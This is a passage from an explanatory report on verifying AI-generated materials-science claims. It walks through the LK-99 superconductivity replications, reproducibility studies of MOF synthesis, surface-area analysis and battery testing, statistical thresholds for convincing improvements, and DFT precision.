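| Search the training data and any files the system could read | There is a close match, or outsiders cannot look | The ordered versions of TaCrO₄ |
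| Search databases by a range of compositions, treating similar elements as one | The formula falls within a known series | TaCr₂O₆ |
| For a crystal, find the nearest known structures | A close match contains the same or similar elements | A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide |
| Search the literature, including theses, patents and older names | An earlier paper describes the same thing in other words | The Erdős problems |
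| Ask several specialists | One of them recognises it and has dated records | Mestre's account of the jumbotrons, if his records support it |

The system that made the claim can help with these searches, but someone should repeat them with different tools. An agent that has misnamed a material will probably search for the wrong name. People should also check any match the agent finds, since the agent may have misread the older paper.

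When a search finds no earlier report of a claim, the chance that the claim is new depends on what share of the system's claims are new. Suppose a search catches 80% of the claims that have been reported before. If 50 of 100 claims are new, the search will catch 40 of the 50 old ones, and 50 of the remaining 60 (83%) will be new. If only 10 of the 100 are new, it will catch 72 of the 90 old ones, and 10 of the remaining 28 (36%) will be new. An empty search is therefore weak evidence of novelty when a system mostly produces variations on known materials.

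Specialists can catch what the databases miss, but they may be competitors who want to have been first, so the checker should ask them for dated drafts, laboratory notebooks or database deposits. The team should also show them only what they need to see, because a specialist who has read the full result may struggle to separate what they already knew from what they just learned.

If none of the searches finds a match, the team should state where it looked, when, and what it searched for. Another chemist can test a claim like "We found no rutile oxide of tantalum and chromium in the ICSD" in minutes, and in MatterGen's case that claim would have been false.

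## Repeating an experiment in other laboratories: LK-99

Other laboratories may fail to reproduce a new finding. In the summer of 2023, dozens of groups tried at once to reproduce a claimed result about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. The claim came from human researchers, not an AI system, but it is a useful example because so many groups tested it so quickly.

On 22 July 2023 a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, of the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a start-up in Seoul, posted two preprints claiming that the material LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. The best one known at ordinary pressure worked only below about −138 °C, so one that worked at room temperature would have transformed power grids and medical scanners. On 24 August the journalist Dan Garisto reported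 in *Nature* that researchers seemed to have solved the puzzle of LK-99, and that it was not a superconductor.

### The recipe and the evidence

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superconductor Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism*, give a recipe with three steps:

1. Heat lead oxide and lead sulphate in air at 725 °C for 24 hours, which makes a mineral called lanarkite.
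2. Heat copper and phosphorus in a sealed, evacuated tube at 550 °C for 48 hours, which makes copper phosphide.
3. Grind the two products together, seal them in another evacuated tube and heat them at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours.

The intended product is lead apatite, a known insulator, with copper replacing about one in ten lead atoms. The team reported that it superconducted up to at least 127 °C, the limit of their equipment.

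The team offered three main signs of superconductivity. The resistance dropped abruptly as a sample cooled through 104.8 °C. Samples responded to a magnetic field by opposing it, and a video showed a piece partly floating above a magnet. The voltage across a sample jumped when the current passed a certain level, which the team took to be the level that destroys superconductivity.

Counting atoms is enough to reveal a flaw in the recipe. One unit of LK-99 needs nine lead atoms and six phosphorus atoms. The ingredients that supply them also bring 18 copper atoms and four or five sulphur atoms, but the product uses only one of the copper atoms and none of the sulphur. Lee and colleagues wrote that the sulphur evaporated, but the vapour could not escape from the sealed tube. Much of it combined with the spare copper to form copper sulphide, Cu₂S, which the team had found in its own sample.

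### Why the signs fell short

A superconductor has zero electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect). Measuring both properties in LK-99 would have shown that it was a superconductor.

The drop at 104.8 °C was only about tenfold, according to Garisto, and left a resistivity of about 0.002 ohm-centimetres, roughly a thousand times that of copper. The resistivity fell further as the sample cooled. Lee and colleagues regarded the noisy reading below about 60 °C as zero, but noise around zero shows only that the resistance is too small for that instrument to detect.

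Many ordinary materials, including water and graphite, weakly oppose a magnetic field. This property, called diamagnetism, can suggest superconductivity only when it is strong. On the usual scale, a material that completely expels the field has a susceptibility of −1. Lee and colleagues reported one sample that responded 5,450 times as strongly as graphite and argued that only superconductivity could explain it. Given lead apatite's density, their figure converts to a susceptibility of about −10, ten times the value for complete expulsion. Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) at the University of Houston called the value unphysically large in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. Such a value is better evidence of a mistake in the measurement or the units than of superconductivity.

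In the video, one edge of the sample seemed to stay on the magnet. Derrick VanGennep, a former condensed-matter researcher at Harvard, told Garisto that a superconductor levitating over a magnet can be spun or even held upside down, and that the sample did not behave this way. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite shavings and filmed it behaving much like the sample.

### The first two weeks

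The earliest replications failed, but they did not settle the question. At the National Physical Laboratory in New Delhi, Kumar, Karn and Awana followed the recipe and obtained an X-ray pattern similar to the original, as they reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023). Their sample did not levitate over a magnet, but it contained more copper sulphide than the Korean one, so a supporter could say that they had made it badly. A group at Beihang University in Beijing reported that its sample was a semiconductor in *Semiconducting transport in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O sintered from Pb₂SO₅ and Cu₃P* (2023).

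Other results looked more hopeful. In early August, Hou, Wei and colleagues (2023) at Southeast University in Nanjing reported zero resistance at 110 K (−163 °C) in *Observation of zero resistance above 100 K in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O*. That would have been remarkable, although nowhere near room temperature. But they had broken up the sample and selected a few pieces to measure, and some other pieces behaved like semiconductors. They found no Meissner effect. They also saw large unexplained jumps in resistance above 250 K, which they suggested might be due to the electrical contacts. A poor contact can also produce a false zero, because the meter records no voltage if its probes become disconnected from the part of the sample that carries the current.

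Meanwhile, unverified videos of floating specks spread on social media, and many people read two theoretical papers as support. Harris (2023), in *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests*, describes calculations by a group in Shenyang and by Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Both found "flat bands", ranges of energy in which electrons move slowly and interact strongly, which sometimes leads to superconductivity. Griffin's post about her paper included a GIF of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, and LK-99's fans were delighted. But she found flat bands only when copper replaced lead at one particular site, and warned that it would be hard to get the copper there.

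These calculations used DFT and started from the structure that the Korean team had proposed. They could suggest that such a crystal might have interesting electronic properties, but not that anyone had made it or that it superconducted. Later calculations undermined even the prediction about its electronic properties. *Structural, electronic, magnetic properties of Cu-doped lead-apatite Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O* (2023) reports that copper has a lower energy at the other lead site, which makes the compound a semiconductor. According to *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023), a different functional splits Griffin's half-filled flat band into a full band and an empty one, even with the copper where she had put it. A team including Leslie Schoop, one of the critics of A-Lab, then used X-rays to determine the structure of its own crystals and calculated that the electrons in the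 flat bands were stuck in place, which tends to produce magnetism instead of superconductivity.

### Explaining the levitation

On 7 August a Peking University team explained the floating in *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples* (Guo, Li and Jia, 2023). They made LK-99 by the published method and brought a magnet up beneath the fragments. Most did not move, but one or two thin flakes stood up on edge, as in the video.

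The flakes turned out to be ferromagnetic, like iron, but only weakly. A long, thin piece of such a material tends to line up with a magnetic field, as a compass needle does. Above the magnet the field points upwards, so the magnet tilts the flake upright without lifting it, and one end stays on the surface. If this explanation is right, the magnet should attract the flake, whereas it would repel a superconductor. When the team moved the magnet sideways under the paper, the flake followed it in small jumps.

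Guo and colleagues also found that the magnetic readings could be misleading. In a very weak field, the standing flake appeared to oppose the field, much as the Korean samples had. In stronger fields, like those near the magnet, its ferromagnetism dominated. A ferromagnet can give a false diamagnetic signal in a weak field if its own magnetisation points against the field.

They did not identify the ferromagnetic ingredient. Copper sulphide is diamagnetic, so it does not explain why the flakes were attracted to the magnet. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023), a later study from Wuhan University, concluded that both diamagnetic and ferromagnetic materials can half levitate, though its own flakes were probably ferromagnetic. The video therefore could not show whether the sample was a superconductor or one of several ordinary materials.

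### A familiar temperature

Guo and colleagues saw no sharp drop in resistance, so they could not explain the one reported in Seoul. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who had studied copper sulphide for years, recognised the temperature of the Korean team's drop, 104.8 °C, because copper sulphide changes its structure at 104 °C.

Jain (2023), in *Phase transition of copper (I) sulfide and its implication for purported superconductivity*, explains how this change resembles superconductivity. Above 104 °C the copper atoms move among the sulphur atoms almost like a liquid, and below it they occupy fixed sites. Contact with air removes a little of the copper, leaving positive charges that carry current. These charges move much more easily through the ordered structure, so the resistance falls sharply on cooling. Jain found a resistance curve of the same shape in measurements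 that a Japanese physicist published in 1951.

The copper sulphide impurity could also account for other signs of superconductivity. Its heat capacity peaks at the temperature where LK-99's did. A large current warms the sample, which can trigger the copper sulphide's transition and make the voltage jump.

Jain did all this without making a sample. In the published version, *Superionic phase transition of copper (I) sulfide*, he acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence and asked for tests on LK-99 without copper sulphide.

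### Testing the impurity

A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had the same suspicion and posted *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu₂S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) on 8 August, a day before Jain's preprint. The team bought pure copper sulphide, pressed it into a pellet and cooled it. Between 112 and 108 °C, the pellet's resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, a factor of more than 2,000, but did not reach zero.

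They also made two samples of LK-99, one with about 5% copper sulphide and one with about 70%. Garisto reports that the difference came from whether an ingredient was heated in a vacuum or in air, and the Korean recipe specifies air. The resistance of the 70% sample dropped steeply near the temperature reported from Seoul, but neither sample reached zero resistance.

Zhu and colleagues added a simple test that the Korean team could have run on its own samples. They measured resistance during both cooling and warming, and in pure copper sulphide the jump came at a temperature about 13 degrees higher during warming. Such a lag is typical of a change in crystal structure, because the new structure has to start forming inside the old one. The ordinary transition to superconductivity has no such lag.

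A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart removed sulphur from the process. They melted phosphate-based ingredients with lamps and slowly grew crystals from the melt, without a crucible (Puphal, Akbar and colleagues, 2023, *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O*). On 14 August they reported transparent, purple-brown crystals with a resistance of several million ohms. Magnetic measurements from 2 to 800 K showed no superconducting transition. One large piece had a susceptibility of about −0.00015, whereas a superconductor's would be −1.

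The copper was unevenly spread through the Stuttgart crystals, and two ways of measuring its average amount disagreed. Someone could still argue that the Korean samples held copper in a special arrangement that the Stuttgart crystals lacked, but they would also have to explain why that arrangement changed its behaviour at almost exactly the same temperature as copper sulphide.

In November, Habamahoro and colleagues on the Houston team reported the most complete comparison. They made two samples with copper sulphide, one without it, and one of copper sulphide alone. The first sample and the pure copper sulphide both showed the drop in resistance, the magnetic shift and the jump in voltage. The sample without copper sulphide showed none of them, and its resistivity was over 100 billion ohm-centimetres. The team also recorded the temperature during the voltage test, which confirmed that the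 current was heating the first sample until the copper sulphide changed structure.

In the second sample, which had the simplest mixture of ingredients, the resistance changed near the expected temperature but in the opposite direction. The team suggested that the sample's different preparation was responsible and did not investigate further. Habamahoro and colleagues told an American Physical Society meeting in 2024 that the team had also reproduced every reported anomaly except the half levitation.

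The Houston sample without copper sulphide came from a different recipe, so it may have differed from the others in more than one way. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu₂S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes a closer control. The researchers made LK-99 by the published recipe, then washed out the copper sulphide with ammonia. They classed the remaining material as a diamagnetic semiconductor.

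### Why repeating the recipe was not enough

The groups in New Delhi, at Peking University and in Houston all made copper sulphide because they followed the same recipe. *Structure and lattice excitations of the copper substituted lead oxyapatite* (2024) describes another sample containing copper sulphide, made months after the impurity had become well known. If every laboratory had made as much copper sulphide as the first Houston sample contained, dozens of them would have confirmed the sharp drop and could all have drawn the wrong conclusion. Using a robot to run the recipe a hundred times would not have removed this risk.

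These replications were not independent checks, because the same excess of sulphur and copper could produce misleading results in all of them. Negative results from the same recipe were not much more reliable, because the amount of impurity varied and nobody knew which batches matched the original material.

The matter was settled by experiments for which superconductivity and copper sulphide predicted different results:

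| Test | If LK-99 superconducts | If copper sulphide is responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure LK-99 without copper sulphide | The resistance still vanishes | There is no drop | No drop, and the material is an insulator |
| Measure copper sulphide alone | A drop at the same temperature would be a coincidence | The same drop appears | The same drop |
| Compare warming with cooling | The transition comes at the same temperature | It comes later on warming | A lag of about 13 degrees in copper sulphide |
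| Measure carefully below the drop | Zero resistance | Low resistance | Low, but not zero |

The first two rows are the most important. Removing the suspected cause eliminated the effect, and the suspected cause produced the effect by itself. Neither experiment exactly repeated what the Korean team did.

### What made it quick

The first detailed explanations came about two weeks after the preprints, and the pure crystals came a week later. Few claims about materials get so much attention, and LK-99 was unusually easy to test. TechCrunch's *It's official* points out that laboratories needed no exotic ingredients or expensive equipment, such as the diamond anvils physicists use to create extreme pressures. The first two steps can run side by side, so one attempt takes less than three days of heating. Many chemistry departments already had a suitable furnace and could spare it for a claim this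 exciting.

The recipe was public but incomplete. Ross Colman, who took part in a live online attempt at Charles University in Prague, told Harris that it left out the size of the equipment and how the temperature should change between stages. It also omitted the fact that the material melts at 925 °C. Other groups were still able to use it to make the same main phase and, more usefully, the same impurity.

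The claim also had a clear criterion, since nobody disputes that a superconductor has zero resistance, whereas people can argue for years about whether a disordered crystal counts as the predicted one. A claim that a new catalyst is slightly better than an old one would have been much harder to settle, even with as many volunteers.

### What the crowd did badly

The public saw a biased selection of the results. Suppose one flake in 50 is thin and magnetic enough to stand on edge. If 20 laboratories each break a sample into 50 flakes, about 20 of the 1,000 flakes will stand up. The laboratories can post videos of those 20, and nobody films the other 980. Hou and colleagues disclosed that some of their pieces were semiconductors, but the title of their paper mentions only zero resistance.

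Both amateurs and professionals added to the confusion. Andrei Bernevig, a theorist at Princeton who worked with Schoop on LK-99, complained to Harris that early statements "from all sides were unchecked" and that social media had been completely detrimental. This seems too harsh a verdict on the whole episode, since the same publicity led people to try making the material. VanGennep, who had left physics for finance, made one of the more useful early contributions with his iron filings, because he proposed an ordinary explanation and tested it, whereas most of the videos only repeated the original effect.

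Much of the work was duplicated. At the University of Manchester, Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*) made the material, measured it and found no signs of superconductivity, as several other teams had. Some repetition was useful, because the differences between laboratories suggested that something other than LK-99 was varying. But after the first few attempts, another sample from the same recipe was far less useful than one made without sulphur. A coordinator could have seen this in the first week, because the Korean team's X-ray data already showed the copper sulphide.

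Outsiders never tested the original LK-99 samples. TechCrunch reported that the Korean team kept them back, saying it needed them until peer review was over. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the team's measurements on the same samples, and anyone who wanted to could blame failed results on the copies.

### Where the claim stands

In August 2023 Lee did not respond to Harris's questions. Hyun-Tak Kim, a co-author at the College of William and Mary, declined to comment because he had submitted the paper to a journal and planned to address criticisms in his reply to a reviewer. Colman thought there was still "a spark of hope" that some rare impurity in the Korean samples superconducted, but added that no one could reproduce an effect that occurred in a single grain of a large batch. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, agreed that nobody was likely to prove that the original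 samples contained no superconductor. He thought the team were competent scientists who had been subtly fooled, and that it was up to them to convince everyone else.

Fuhrer's view is the right one for a checker to take. The replications removed the reasons for thinking that any grain made in Seoul was a superconductor, though they did not prove that none was.

Some researchers kept looking, and in January 2024 they posted a preprint titled *Possible Meissner effect near room temperature in copper-substituted lead apatite*. Even if such a magnetic signal were real, confirming superconductivity would also require zero resistance in the same sample, and a second laboratory would have to find both. No such confirmation has changed the general view. In July 2026, Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Achieved Superconductivity at Highest Temperature Yet*, reported a new record at normal pressure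 but still described superconductors as needing extreme conditions. Two months later, the journalist Gayoung Lee (2026), in *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?*, asked physicists why the materials have to be so cold.

### A protocol for a fast replication

A small, coordinated group could probably have reached the same verdict with much less work. For a claim like LK-99, it might proceed as follows:

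1. **Agree on the criterion first.** The group writes down which measurements would count as success, and how sensitive they must be. A video doesn't count.
2. **Ask for the original sample.** At least two laboratories measure it without damaging it. If the claimants refuse, the group says so in its report.
3. **Ask how often the recipe works.** The claimants state how many batches they made and how many showed the effect.
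4. **List the by-products.** Someone balances the chemical equation, identifies every phase in the X-ray pattern, and looks up what each one does near the reported temperature.
5. **Divide the work.** A few laboratories follow the recipe exactly. Others make the material without the main impurity, and one measures the impurity alone.
6. **Exchange coded samples.** Each laboratory measures pieces from the others without knowing which is which. The set includes a known superconductor, to show that the instrument can recognise a real zero when it is cold enough.
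7. **Report every attempt.** Each laboratory registers a batch before heating it and publishes the result, including how many pieces it measured and how it chose them.

The third step matters because it determines how much can be concluded from a failure. If a recipe works in 30% of laboratories, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If it works in only 5%, the chance is about 60%. These figures apply only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons, which is not the case if they all follow the same misleading instruction.

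A rule for stopping should therefore depend on more than the number of failures. The group could stop when two laboratories have made the material without the impurity and found no effect, and controls have reproduced each main sign without the claimed cause. Tests of LK-99 had met the first condition by mid-August, with the Stuttgart crystals and a second, nearly sulphide-free sample from New Delhi, described in *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023). They had also largely met the second, with the iron filings and the copper sulphide pellet as controls.

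The group should also say in advance what would make it start again. For a superconductor, that could be a single sample that both has zero resistance and expels a magnetic field, and that its makers are willing to send to another laboratory.

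## How often materials experiments repeat

Dozens of laboratories tried to reproduce LK-99 within weeks. Most new materials attract no such effort, so chemists seldom learn whether other laboratories could reproduce a reported result. The few studies that have measured reproducibility show that competent laboratories often disagree, even when they start from the same recipe, ingredients or data. Anyone judging a claim from an AI system needs to know how much disagreement is normal.

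### Whether anyone tries

Much of the evidence concerns metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Agrawal, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeat synthesis in materials chemistry obey a power law?*, picked 130 MOFs at random from those first reported between 2007 and 2013. They checked more than 4,600 papers that cited the original reports to see whether anyone had made the same material again, for any purpose. They found no repeat for 115 of the 130.

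*Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* (Sholl, 2026) extended the search from 2018 to 2024. With another 1,339 papers included, the number of materials without a repeat fell to 108 of 130, or 83%. Of the other 22, 12 had a single repeat, and one popular framework accounted for 18 of the 58 repeats. Agrawal and colleagues had already noticed this uneven pattern, along with a few "supermaterials", such as HKUST-1, that chemists have made far more often than the pattern would predict.

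Even the 17% figure for repeats overstates replication. *Toward Reliable and Reproducible Research in Organic Photocatalysis by Carbon Nitride* reports that the share reproduced by different groups in the original study was only 6%. Sholl adds that the two reports often share only a powder X-ray pattern, and MOFs with very similar patterns can take up very different amounts of gas.

But the 83% is not a failure rate. Sholl thinks the simplest explanation is that chemistry rewards originality and there are always more materials to make. Some chemists may have tried to make a known material, failed, and not reported it. Others probably succeeded but didn't report it because the material was only a step towards a new variant.

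Sholl also looked for support in DFT calculations, which were available for 50 of the 130 MOFs. In 29 cases, the calculated volume of the repeating block was within 5% of the measured one. With these included, about a third of the materials have some support beyond the original report. A matching volume is weaker evidence than a second synthesis because it doesn't show whether the recipe works.

### Measuring the same material

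An adsorption isotherm measures how much gas a material takes up at each pressure while the temperature stays fixed. In 2017 Park, Howe and Sholl compared published carbon dioxide isotherms for the same metal-organic frameworks (MOFs). About 20% were outliers, according to slides on the study published by the National Academies, and only nine materials had four or more measurements. Later studies covered other gases. Sholl reports that 16.5% of the 1,062 repeated isotherms in the whole series were outliers.

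Chemistry World's *A question of reproducibility* took the first study to mean that a reported result could have a one in five chance of being wrong. That is a reasonable warning, but the number measures how often a result disagrees with the others, which could themselves share an error. Nobody can identify an outlier when only one group has measured a material. The comparison also can't show why results disagreed, because each group made its own samples, used its own instruments and analysed its own data.

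Osterrieth, Rampersad and colleagues (2021), in *How Reproducible Are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?*, isolated the last of these steps. They sent 18 finished isotherms to about 60 expert laboratories and asked each to calculate the materials' surface areas. The usual method, from the 1930s, estimates how much gas would cover the surface in a single layer:

x / [n(1 − x)] = 1/(n₁c) + [(c − 1)/(n₁c)] · x

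Here x is the pressure as a fraction of the pressure at which the gas would condense, n is the amount adsorbed, n₁ is the amount in one complete layer, and c reflects how strongly the gas sticks. The analyst plots the left side against x and looks for a range where the points form a straight line. The slope and intercept of that line add up to 1/n₁, and multiplying n₁ by the area each molecule covers gives the surface area.

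The calculated surface area depends on which range of the isotherm the analyst picks. For the metal-organic framework NU-1104, the results ranged from 1,757 to 9,341 square metres per gram. The highest and lowest results differed by at least 300 square metres per gram for each of the 18 isotherms, although 90% of the groups said they had followed the standard rules for choosing a range.

Osterrieth and colleagues then wrote a program, BETSI, that tries every range and keeps those that satisfy the rules. For NU-1104, this cut the spread in area estimates from more than 7,500 to 235, so most of the disagreement came from people applying the rules loosely. For a related material, only one of 9,409 ten-point ranges passed, and an analyst working by hand would be very unlikely to find it. Other isotherms have many valid ranges that give quite different areas, so the program needs an extra rule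 to pick one.

A program like this makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily correct. The equation was meant for open surfaces, and chemists still argue about how well it applies to very narrow pores.

Laboratories can isolate the effect of instruments by measuring portions of one sample. *Powering precision* describes such a test on a battery powder intended as a reference material. The laboratories' particle size measurements had a relative standard deviation of only 2–4%. Results can vary much more when the measurement is less established. Sholl recalls a 1990 exercise in which laboratories measured how strongly polymer solutions resist stretching. Their results differed by a factor of 1,000, even though the samples all came from one place. This prompted researchers to develop methods that proved more reliable in a later exercise.

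### Following the same recipe

Boström, Emmerling and colleagues (2024), in *How Reproducible is the Synthesis of Zr–Porphyrin Metal–Organic Frameworks?*, asked ten laboratories to make two MOFs, PCN-222 and PCN-224. Both consist of zirconium clusters joined by porphyrins, which are large ring-shaped molecules, but the pieces connect differently. Each laboratory received the same detailed instructions to dissolve the ingredients with benzoic acid, heat them at 120 °C for one or two days, and wash the product. The laboratories then sent half of each product to Stuttgart, where the lead team measured all the samples. This largely removed differences in instruments and analysis, leaving differences in ingredients and handling.

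Only one of the ten laboratories made pure PCN-222, and three made none. Three laboratories obtained a pure product with the PCN-224 recipe, but its porphyrins were arranged at random instead of in PCN-224's regular pattern. The success rate for PCN-224 is therefore either 30% or zero, depending on whether a disordered version counts. The A-Lab team and its critics disagreed on the same question. The lead team had already made pure samples with its scaled-up recipes, so the recipes can work.

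The instructions specified the solvent, temperature, time and concentrations, but did not control vial size or how long the product soaked between washes. Vials ranged from 20 to 50 millilitres, and their size affects the pressure inside. Reagent purity also varied. Boström and colleagues mainly suspect water. Zirconium chloride absorbs it from the air, and the participants worked in climates from desert to humid subtropical. One group used a water-free zirconium source and got no known framework from either recipe. Stray crystals from earlier work can also cause a reaction to form the wrong product. The study didn't vary these factors one at a time, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

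One success in ten laboratories also doesn't give a success rate for materials in general. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and chemists already knew that these frameworks were troublesome. But if a recipe works in only 10% of laboratories, three failed repeats in a row would reduce the odds that the material is real by only about a quarter.

A recipe can also depend on an impurity. Sholl describes a study of the framework MUF-16 in which trace impurities in the starting mixture helped stabilise the crystals' gas uptake. A laboratory using purer chemicals could therefore follow every written step and still make a worse material.

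One remedy is to record more about each experiment. *Material Preparation Information File (MPIF)* proposes a standard file for MOF recipes, which includes details such as the source of the zirconium. This helps only with details that chemists already suspect matter. *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks* (Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2019) points out that chemists also rely on unwritten guidelines, which they learn partly from failures they never publish. The team had to recreate a typical series of failed attempts before a machine-learning model could extract such guidelines.

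Another remedy is to replace the ingredient that causes trouble. *Ultrafast synthesis of zirconium-porphyrin framework nanocrystals from alkoxide precursors* reports recipes without zirconium chloride. A second group repeated them and obtained PCN-222 and both forms of PCN-224, with and without the regular pattern. One successful repeat is modest evidence, but the ten laboratories that tried the older recipe for PCN-224 had worse results.

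### Building the same battery

Building a device adds steps at which laboratories can differ. In *Benchmarking the reproducibility of all-solid-state battery cell performance*, Puls, Nazmutdinova and colleagues tested batteries in which lithium ions move through a solid instead of a liquid. They sent 21 experienced groups the same electrode material, solid electrolyte and indium foil. The groups supplied their own lithium and assembled the cells in their own way, but followed the same schedule of charging and discharging. The organisers analysed all the data.

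Only 39 of the 68 cells (57%) completed 50 cycles. Of the others, 21 failed because of preparation problems, such as broken pellets, and most of the rest failed during cycling. Battery papers rarely report how many cells failed.

The working cells also varied widely. Puls and colleagues excluded five with abnormally low starting voltages and one that its makers had cycled between the wrong voltages. The remaining 33 had initial capacities from 21 to 143 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g), with a median of 122. Earlier papers on similar cells had reported 106 to 142 mAh/g, which is about the same maximum but a much higher minimum. The earlier cells weren't identical to these, but the higher minimum suggests that researchers mostly publish results from their better cells.

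Because the main ingredients were the same, most of the spread probably came from assembly. Some groups pressed the layers together for thousands of times longer than others. No single setting explained which groups did well, and Puls and colleagues suspect uneven mixing of the powders and weighing errors. Almost all the cells that performed well had started at 2.5 volts or more, so a lower starting voltage is a simple early warning.

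### The smallest improvement one laboratory can report

These results let us estimate how large an improvement must be before anyone should believe it. Suppose an AI research agent proposes an additive, and a laboratory finds that it raises a battery's capacity by about 10%, from 122 to 134 mAh/g.

In the groups that reported three cells, the standard deviation within a group averaged 7 mAh/g. If the laboratory makes three cells with the additive and three without, the smallest difference that stands out from chance at the usual 95% level is

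2.78 × 7 × √(2/3) ≈ 16 mAh/g

The factor of 2.78 is large because six cells give only a rough estimate of the spread. The laboratory's improvement of 12 is too small to report as a finding.

The laboratory might skip the cells without the additive and compare its result with a capacity that another group has published. The difference then includes everything that varies between laboratories. Dividing the full range of capacities by four gives a rough standard deviation of 30 mAh/g, of which about 29 remains after removing the spread within groups. With three cells in each laboratory, the smallest convincing difference becomes

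1.96 × √[2 × (29² + 7²/3)] ≈ 81 mAh/g

| Comparison | Three cells of each kind | Ten cells of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the additive, in one laboratory | 16 mAh/g | 7 mAh/g |
| One laboratory's cells against another's published result | 81 mAh/g | 81 mAh/g |

Making more cells helps with the first comparison but not the second. The figures are rough, because the capacities don't follow a bell curve and the groups were free to use very different equipment, but the gap between the rows is so large that better statistics would hardly change the advice. An agent that searches published papers for the best capacity is making the second kind of comparison, so its ranking may reflect differences between laboratories more than differences between materials.

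A side-by-side test in one laboratory shows only that the additive works there. The additive might help loosely pressed cells but not well-made ones. If the true benefit varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 mAh/g, no single laboratory could establish an average benefit across laboratories smaller than about 20 mAh/g, however many cells it made. To support a general claim, several laboratories would each need to make cells with and without the additive and compare them.

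### Repeating a calculation

Calculations repeat much better than syntheses, although this took work. Different DFT programs solve the same equations with different numerical shortcuts, and they used to disagree noticeably even about silicon. Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 programs in 40 variants in 2016. All used the same functional, so they should have given the same answers. The team calculated how the energy of 71 crystals, each a pure element, changes with volume, and measured the gap between any two methods a and b as

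Δ = √[average of (E_b(V) − E_a(V))²]

taken over volumes within 6% of the crystal's natural one. Recent methods agreed about as well as high-precision experiments do, while some older ones did not. On this measure, modern programs differ by less than 1 meV per atom, according to a summary on the forum Matter Modeling Stack Exchange.

Pure elements are an easy test for programs that people mostly use on compounds. In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) therefore extended the comparison to 960 crystals, covering 96 elements and including six oxides of each. They took reference values from two programs that treat every electron explicitly and used them to test and improve nine faster methods. Software chose the settings and ran the calculations, so that other groups could repeat them exactly.

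This agreement is reassuring about bugs and shortcuts but provides little evidence about whether a predicted crystal is stable. Programs that use the same functional share its errors, and Bosoni and colleagues distinguish precision (agreement between programs) from accuracy (agreement with experiment). Δ also lines up the two energy curves at their lowest points before comparing them, so it tests their shapes and not the energy differences between compounds, which determine the convex hull.

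The databases that Di Gianluca and colleagues compared differed by about 100 meV per atom for two compounds. A discrepancy that large probably comes from different settings, corrections or assumed structures rather than the programs. People can check all three without an experiment.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

When two laboratories get different results, they can narrow down the cause by sharing one thing at a time, starting with whatever is easiest to send.

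| What the laboratories share | Likely source if the difference disappears |
|---|---|
| The raw data, which one person analyses for both | Choices in the analysis |
| One finished sample, which both measure | Something in how each laboratory made its sample |
| One batch of ingredients, which both use | Impurities or water in the ingredients |
| A visit or a full video of the procedure | Steps that nobody wrote down |

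If both laboratories measure the same sample and disagree, the difference comes from the instruments or from how the sample was handled, but samples can also change in transit. In Boström's study, one product looked much more crystalline to the group that made it than it did in Stuttgart several weeks later.

### Whether robots help

A robot can weigh, mix and heat the same way every time, which should reduce variation within a laboratory. *An automated platform for “on-demand” high-speed catalyst synthesis by flame spray pyrolysis* describes a machine that makes catalyst powders by burning a spray of dissolved metals. Across 28 batches from four production runs, the surface areas of batches with the same composition varied by about 4.5%. This is good consistency, but all the batches came from one machine, so the result does not show whether a second machine elsewhere would produce the same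 powder.

In the battery example, suppose a robot reduced the standard deviation within a laboratory from 7 to 1 mAh/g. With three cells of each kind, the smallest convincing difference in a side-by-side test would fall from 16 to about 2 mAh/g. For a comparison with another laboratory's result, it would fall only from 81 to 80 mAh/g. If the robot always pressed its cells too briefly, every cell would have the same flaw, and the small error bars could make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

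Robots could reduce the differences between laboratories if they recorded what people leave out, such as humidity and the exact heating profile, and varied these factors deliberately. A good test would use robots of different designs, since identical ones could share a bias.

Sholl proposes that automated laboratories routinely make several independent samples of any material they identify as interesting and report how much the samples differ. Sholl also suggests, as a "grand challenge", that one of these laboratories try to make all 130 of the MOFs in the original survey. If different automated laboratories attempted the same list and published their failures, chemists would learn how often a published recipe works and how much its success depends on the person or machine following it.

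## Auditing the work of an AI research agent

A laboratory can report how much its samples vary only if it records all of them, including the failures. AI research agents could keep such records unusually well, because most of their work takes place on computers that can save every step. An agent's files can include every unpromising graph, whereas a scientist rarely notes them all down. If the people running the agent save and share its files, an auditor can examine much more than the finished paper.

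### What an agent leaves behind

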